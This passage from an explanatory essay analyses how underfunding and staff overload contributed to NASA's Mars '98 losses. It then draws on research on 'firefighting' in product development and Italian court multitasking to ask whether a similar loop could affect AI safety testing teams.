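After it lost Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL had another chance to find the fault. It assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong during the landing, and they listed a false touchdown signal among the possibilities. Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software satisfied them, but that description turned out to be wrong. Repeating the test with the sensors wired correctly would probably have helped more than adding reviewers.

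The lander's carrier also brought two small probes, called Deep Space 2, which were supposed to hit the ground at about 200 metres a second and look for water ice. JPL had planned to test a complete probe by crashing it into a target with its power on. Midway through the project, it cancelled that test because of the schedule and because it wanted the hardware for another test. Senior managers at JPL and NASA agreed to the cancellation. Neither probe was heard from after arrival, and the investigators found four plausible explanations but could not choose among them.

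Without data from the descent, NASA could learn much less from the failure, which also weakened the case for flying many cheap missions. The investigators thought the decision not to transmit this data was reasonable for a project short of money, but indefensible for a programme that planned to land on Mars again.

### Two spacecraft for the price of Pathfinder

NASA developed Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander as one project, Mars '98. Young's team compared its development costs with Pathfinder's, excluding launch and operations costs.

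| Development cost, in millions of 1999 dollars | Pathfinder | Mars '98 |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Scientific instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | None |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Young's team thought the project was underfunded by at least 30%, even after allowing for what it saved by developing two spacecraft together. That implies a shortfall of at least $56 million if the 30% is a share of the money the project received, or about $81 million if it is a share of what the project needed.

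The project cut management and mission engineering especially hard, although it had twice as many spacecraft as Pathfinder. Matching Pathfinder's spending in those two areas would have cost another $10 million, about 5% of the total. This suggests that some of the missing oversight would have been fairly cheap, although $10 million would not have covered the whole shortfall.

JPL assigned only about ten people, plus part-time consultants, to oversee the development. At Lockheed Martin, many staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. In many important technical areas, one person did all the work, so no colleague was available to catch mistakes. JPL's investigators concluded that these conditions had disrupted communication between groups and left people too little time to consider the consequences of their decisions.

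Young's team also explained why nobody corrected the budget. Lockheed Martin had made an aggressively low bid, and JPL's managers believed that NASA headquarters would not allow any increase. They wanted to keep a good relationship with headquarters and did not press their concerns. Headquarters took this as agreement that the project could succeed with the money it had.

### Shared staff, low budgets and fixed dates

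Opportunities to launch to Mars last about a month and come roughly every 26 months, so a project that isn't ready faces a long delay. Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor also had launch windows, but they had adequate margins of money and time, and both succeeded. Deep Space 1, which tested new technology, lacked such margins. It also succeeded, but it was not going to a planet, so its managers could delay the launch by several months and drop some of its goals. A fixed date therefore seems most dangerous when a project is already short of money and staff. Drug reviewers face a similar danger when a deadline arrives before they have finished.

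Sharing navigators explains much more about the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter than about the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software fault dated from before launch, so extra navigators would not have helped. Its problem was that the project had too few engineers and did too little testing. Sharing navigators did not cause the orbiter's unit error, but it made them less likely to find it. A complete test of the ground software before launch could have caught the error without more navigators.

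Poor communication is harder to separate from the shortage of staff, because busy people have less time to consult one another. The navigators were also in California while the spacecraft's operators were in Denver, and the handover at launch had separated them from the mission's developers. Investigators found the wrong units within two days of the navigators' discussion with the engineers. This suggests a similar discussion in April might have saved the spacecraft, although people search harder after a loss.

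Low budgets contributed to most of these problems. JPL created the shared operations team to save money, and lack of money also limited testing and oversight. But filing a formal report about the navigation data would have cost almost nothing.

The reports can't show how much each cause contributed. Young's team examined only six missions, three of which failed, and it already knew which ones had failed when it looked for differences between the missions. The successful missions tended to have several advantages at once, including experienced managers and staff who stayed from development into operations. Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander also shared a budget and a manager, so they are not fully independent examples.

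### Whether the policy was sound

Goldin told a Senate committee in 2000 that NASA had launched 146 payloads in eight years and that all but 10 missions had succeeded, according to Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000). That is a success rate of about 93% across NASA's missions, but the rate was 50% for the six deep-space missions that JPL had flown under the policy.

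Young's team still recommended keeping the policy. Young told reporters that it remained worthwhile but that NASA had put too much emphasis on "cheaper", according to Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs*. The board that investigated Mars Climate Orbiter similarly concluded that NASA had successfully cut costs while doing more, but then kept going until some projects became too risky.

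A rough cost comparison supports this view. Mars Global Surveyor, Pathfinder and Mars '98 together cost about $634 million to develop, including the value of equipment inherited from an earlier mission. Two of the four main spacecraft worked, which comes to about $317 million per working spacecraft. If Viking cost 15 times as much as Pathfinder, its two orbiters and two landers cost about $735 million each. The Viking spacecraft could do more, and the two sets of figures may not cover the same expenses. The comparison therefore shows only that the small missions could lose half their spacecraft and still be fairly cheap.

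Scientific output is arguably a better measure than the number of working spacecraft. Dillon and Madsen (2015) asked in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* whether NASA had taken too much risk or overreacted to failure. According to a blog post, *The "faster better cheaper" idea probably suffered* (2019), they found that faster-better-cheaper missions produced more scientific publications per dollar than traditional ones.

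Critics thought the policy's three aims of faster, better and cheaper were incompatible. Musani, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, quotes their advice to "pick any two." He also lists problems with small missions unrelated to the Mars '98 budget. The Lewis satellite failed soon after reaching orbit, the WIRE telescope lost its coolant, and NASA cancelled a satellite called Clark before launch. The Los Angeles Times editorial *NASA, We Have a Problem* blamed the policy for forcing engineers to cut corners.

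The policy also gave managers no clear point at which to stop cutting. NASA never defined "faster, better, cheaper", so each project manager had to decide which risks were acceptable, and Young's team had to write its own definition. Pathfinder's success could easily have been taken as a sign that the next project could manage with less. Goldin later admitted that he had pushed too hard and "stretched the system too thin".

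The evidence against the size of the cuts is stronger than the evidence against flying many small missions. Suppose NASA had spent the Mars '98 money on a single spacecraft with a 90% chance of success. Two underfunded spacecraft would still have produced more successes on average if each had a better than 45% chance. But if each had a 50% chance, NASA would have been more likely to lose everything. The chance of losing both would have been 25% if they failed independently and 50% if the same weaknesses always made them fail together, compared with a 10% chance of losing the single spacecraft.

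Losing both spacecraft can also disrupt later missions. The aerospace journalist Graham Warwick reported that NASA cancelled a lander planned for 2001 while it acted on the findings of Young's team.

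## How overload feeds itself in product development

A troubled project can damage later ones even when it succeeds. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, describe a maker of recreational products that decided late to launch a model they call Project X. The company's best developers were busy elsewhere, so the team rushed the early planning, and prototypes later revealed serious flaws. Delaying X would have disrupted other products designed to fit it, so developers worked almost non-stop for months, with help from engineers on other projects. X launched on time with only minor problems. But managers didn't change the schedules of the projects that had lost engineers, and those projects reached the design stage with their early work unfinished.

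The researchers call this *firefighting*, the unplanned use of staff to fix problems found late in development. They first noticed how much it mattered while studying four American makers of cars, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and recreational products. One of the four then let them follow three successive model years. They interviewed every team that completed a product, read the problem logs and spent more than 15 months there.

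*Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, by Black and Repenning, describes one manufacturer in more detail. Its teams found most problems late, and waited until shortly before launch to fix even the ones they found early. Many engineers started serious design only at the prototype that was supposed to mark the end of design. A manager quoted by Repenning said, "We are starving the ensuing model years to make the one we are on."

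These studies provide good evidence of firefighting and how it spreads. They don't compare overloaded companies with similar ones that kept spare staff, so they can't show how much of the trouble overload caused.

### A surprise of 25 units, and one of 35

Suppose a company launches one product a year and can do 110 units of work a year. Late-stage work on this year's product takes 60 units, and early-stage work on next year's takes 40. That leaves 10 units of *slack*, capacity kept free in normal times to absorb surprises. When there is too much to do, the company does late-stage work first. Each unit of early-stage work it skips adds 1.5 units of late-stage work the following year. These figures are invented, and the example is much simpler than the researchers' model.

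Now a surprise adds 25 units of work in one year only. Slack absorbs 10 of them, and the company skips 15 units of early work. The next year, late work takes 82.5 units (60 plus 1.5 times 15), which leaves 27.5 for early work, 12.5 too few. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a surprise of 35 units. The last column shows how much work the company would have to drop that year to start recovering, if it had not acted earlier.

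| Year | Early work skipped after a surprise of 25 | Early work skipped after a surprise of 35 | Work to drop after the surprise of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | More than 5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 27.5 | More than 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 31.3 | More than 11.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 36.9 | More than 16.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 (all of it) | More than 25.3 |

In the fifth year, the company is back to normal after the smaller surprise, but after the larger one it has stopped doing early work altogether, even though the surprise ended four years earlier.

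If the company skips *s* units of work one year, it skips 1.5*s* − 10 the next, so a company that skips 20 units will skip 20 every year. This happens after a surprise that adds 30 units of work, because the company has enough slack to absorb the first ten. After a smaller surprise, the amount skipped falls each year until it reaches zero, and after a larger one it rises each year.

More slack raises this threshold quickly. In the example, the threshold is three times the slack, so a company with five units of slack can recover from any surprise smaller than 15 units. A company with no slack can't recover from any surprise. A company with more than 20 units of slack always recovers, because even after a year with no early work, it can finish all its late work and have time left over.

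Adding capacity is much less effective after the collapse than before it. Once the company has stopped doing early work, each product needs 120 units of late work and the company can do only 110, so it launches each product with ten units unfinished. Five more units of capacity would have prevented the collapse, but now they would all go into late work. To recover, the company needs more than ten extra units every year, or more than 30 in a single year.

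### The published model

The formal version is in Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. It also has one launch a year, with two products in progress and priority for the one closer to launch. The main difference is that skipped early work makes mistakes more likely, instead of adding a fixed amount of late work. If a company did a fraction *f* of the early work on a product, the chance that its engineers get a design task wrong is

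*d* = *p* + *q*(1 − *f*)

where *p* is the chance of a mistake that early work can't prevent, and *q* is the extra chance when the company does no early work. In a simplified version of the model, the fraction of early work that the company completes on the next product is then

(*K* − *D* / (1 − *d*)) / *C*

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. *K* is the number of tasks the company can do in a year, *D* is the number of design tasks and *C* is the number of early tasks. Dividing *D* by 1 − *d* allows for the fact that engineers can also get a correction wrong and have to do it again.

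In Repenning's main simulation, the chance of a mistake on a task is about 19% if engineers do all the early work and 75% if they do none. If they correct every mistake, they need an average of 1.2 attempts per task in the first case and four in the second. Skipping the first half of the early work adds about 0.7 attempts per task, and skipping the second half adds another 2.1. The invented example understates this increase because it adds the same 1.5 units throughout.

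The example still behaves like Repenning's simplified model, but it changes more slowly. In Repenning's model, a company that does 60% of its early work one year will do about 70% the next, while one that does 40% will fall to about 25%. In the example, those figures are 65% and 35%. In Repenning's full simulation, the company recovers from a one-year increase of 20% in its workload but not from one of 25%. In Black and Repenning's more detailed model, it can recover from an increase of nearly 40%. After a larger increase, the quality of its products falls by about 15% and stays at that level. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, and a manager shouldn't treat any of these percentages as a safe limit.

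Repenning also finds that a threshold exists only when the company has enough capacity if it does its early work but too little if it skips it, which in the example means between 100 and 120 units a year. Below 100, the company declines even without a surprise. Above 120, it always recovers, but it is paying for as much capacity as it would need if it never did early work, which cancels the savings early work was supposed to bring. The loop also disappears if early work saves less effort than it takes. If each skipped unit added only 0.8 units of late work, every shortfall would shrink on its own.

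The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, most importantly that launch dates are fixed and that the project closest to launch always gets priority. Both assumptions fit the companies the researchers visited, but a company that can delay a launch has another way out of overload. David Ford, an engineer at Texas A&M University, and a colleague later extended the idea to single projects, in which correcting old work can overwhelm new progress.

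### Remedies that worked in the simulation

Black and Repenning tried several remedies, starting with those the manufacturer was considering. Changing the date of the first prototype only slowed the decline. Correcting only the most important fifth of the late problems didn't remove the threshold either, even though the simulation assumed engineers could identify them instantly and without effort.

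Postponing unfinished parts to the next year kept the quality of each launch high, but the postponed work piled up. After a large surprise, the company launched a smaller and smaller share of what it had planned.

Cancelling unfinished parts worked much better, especially when managers did it early. If they cancelled six months before launch, the company recovered fully from surprises of up to about 70% of its normal workload, and after larger ones it settled at 96% of full performance. If they cancelled 12 months before launch, it lost a lot of that year's planned products but then recovered at once. Waiting increases the amount of work the company has to drop, from six units in the first year to 26 in the fifth (last column of the table).

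The researchers also propose a strict limit on how many projects can enter detailed design, with managers cancelling the rest. They want it to be strict because managers who can make exceptions probably will. The limit should also encourage project leaders to do their early work, since they would have to show that their project deserves a place. The simulations tested only the cancellation of unfinished work, not this limit.

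They didn't test reserving staff for early work either, but we can do so in the invented example. Suppose the company always keeps 40 units for early work, so late work gets the other 70. After the surprise of 35, it has 25 units of late work left over in the first year, 15 in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. It recovers from a surprise that would otherwise have trapped it, but only after three launches with unfinished work. That may be acceptable when the result is a squeaky hinge, but not when it is a fault that could injure someone, so a company that makes dangerous products would need the slack as well.

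When the simulated engineers tested designs only if they had nothing else to do, the company eventually recovered from a surprise of any size. They weren't finding late problems, so they weren't leaving early work to fix them. Black and Repenning don't recommend this policy, because quality fell dramatically at first. But the result shows that extra testing just before launch can make the loop worse if the company has no spare staff to fix the problems it finds. Extra testing during early work helps if enough of the design exists to test.

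### Why managers resist

Moving engineers to a troubled project helps that project quickly and visibly. The harm appears in other projects a year or more later, when few people will connect it with the decision. In the example, the company that accepts 35 extra units may deliver them all in the first year, so its managers conclude that their staff can always do a little more.

Managers may then blame the staff because, as Repenning points out, they see engineers doing less and less early work, which looks like poor discipline. They may respond by asking for more reports or setting higher targets, and both add to the overload. One company he studied gave its teams only as many people as a new, more efficient process would need, hoping to force them to adopt it. The change failed because the teams still had projects under way that needed more people, since engineers had skipped the early work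 on them.

Cancelling a project is also unpopular with the people working on it, who have an incentive to exaggerate how close it is to being finished. And companies often reward the engineers who rescue projects. A senior manager told Repenning and colleagues that his company made heroes of people who forced through a late change, and didn't value those who had done routine testing months earlier.

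Adopting new tools to avoid these choices adds work at first, because staff have to learn to use them. Repenning and colleagues advise overloaded companies against introducing new tools without also reducing the workload. AI testers who hope automation will ease their workload should probably introduce it before they are overloaded.

### Judges with too many open trials

Limiting the number of projects under way also lets some finish sooner, a benefit the firefighting model leaves out. Suppose an evaluator has two ten-day jobs. If it does one after the other, it finishes them on days 10 and 20. If it alternates daily, it finishes them on days 19 and 20, so one client waits nine days longer and the other gains nothing. Any time spent remembering where each job had got to would add to the delay.

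Good evidence on switching comes from Italian courts. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015), in *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, found that among judges who received the same workload, those who kept more trials open at once took longer to complete their cases. A lottery assigns cases to judges, according to *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin*, an earlier version of the study, so the difference is unlikely to arise because slow judges choose to work on many trials or get harder ones.

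In a later study, *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (2016), Bray, Persico and colleagues persuaded six appeal judges in Rome to prioritize their oldest cases instead of the hearings that had waited longest. Compared with 44 other judges, the six cut the average length of a case by 111 days, or 12%, and ended with 87 fewer open cases each. Litigants also appealed against their rulings 3.8% less often, so the judges don't seem to have gained speed by being careless.

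Six judges who agreed to change are a small and possibly unusual group. Bray and colleagues also note that earlier research found both advantages and disadvantages in working on several things at once. For example, an AI tester waiting for a long run to finish would waste time if they started nothing else, so a limit of two or three evaluations per team may be better than one.

### What the same loop would look like in AI testing

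For AI testers, early work includes building new tests and checking that sandboxes are sealed, while late work includes responding to incidents and retesting models just before launch. If an incident takes people away from building a test, a later model may be released with a fault that the test would have found, and that fault could cause the next incident.

To find out whether this happens, researchers would need records of how testers spend their hours, like those the Federal Reserve keeps for its supervisors. They could see whether teams that spent more time on incidents completed fewer new tests, and whether later incidents involved faults the missing tests were meant to catch. A rush of new models could cause both more incidents and fewer new tests, so the best cases to study would be incidents unrelated to a team's own workload. The strongest evidence would be test-building that stayed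 low after the incident work ended, because an ordinary staff shortage would end when the extra work did.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about 2026 don't establish that this loop occurred. OpenAI moved staff to safety and security work after the Hugging Face attack, but that would start the loop only if those people had been building tests or doing other preventive work. Anthropic reassigned engineers from product development, which probably reduced its work on features rather than tests. Its April backlog of faulty training environments fits the loop better, but the company doesn't attribute the backlog to incidents drawing reviewers away.

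The loop could be stronger or weaker in AI than in manufacturing. Developers release models every few weeks, so skipped work might cause trouble within months. But they can reuse many tests, and they can delay a launch more easily than a company with an annual model year. OpenAI's pauses in August and September relieved its staff in this way, though most of the paused work later resumed, so the pauses were closer to postponements than cancellations.
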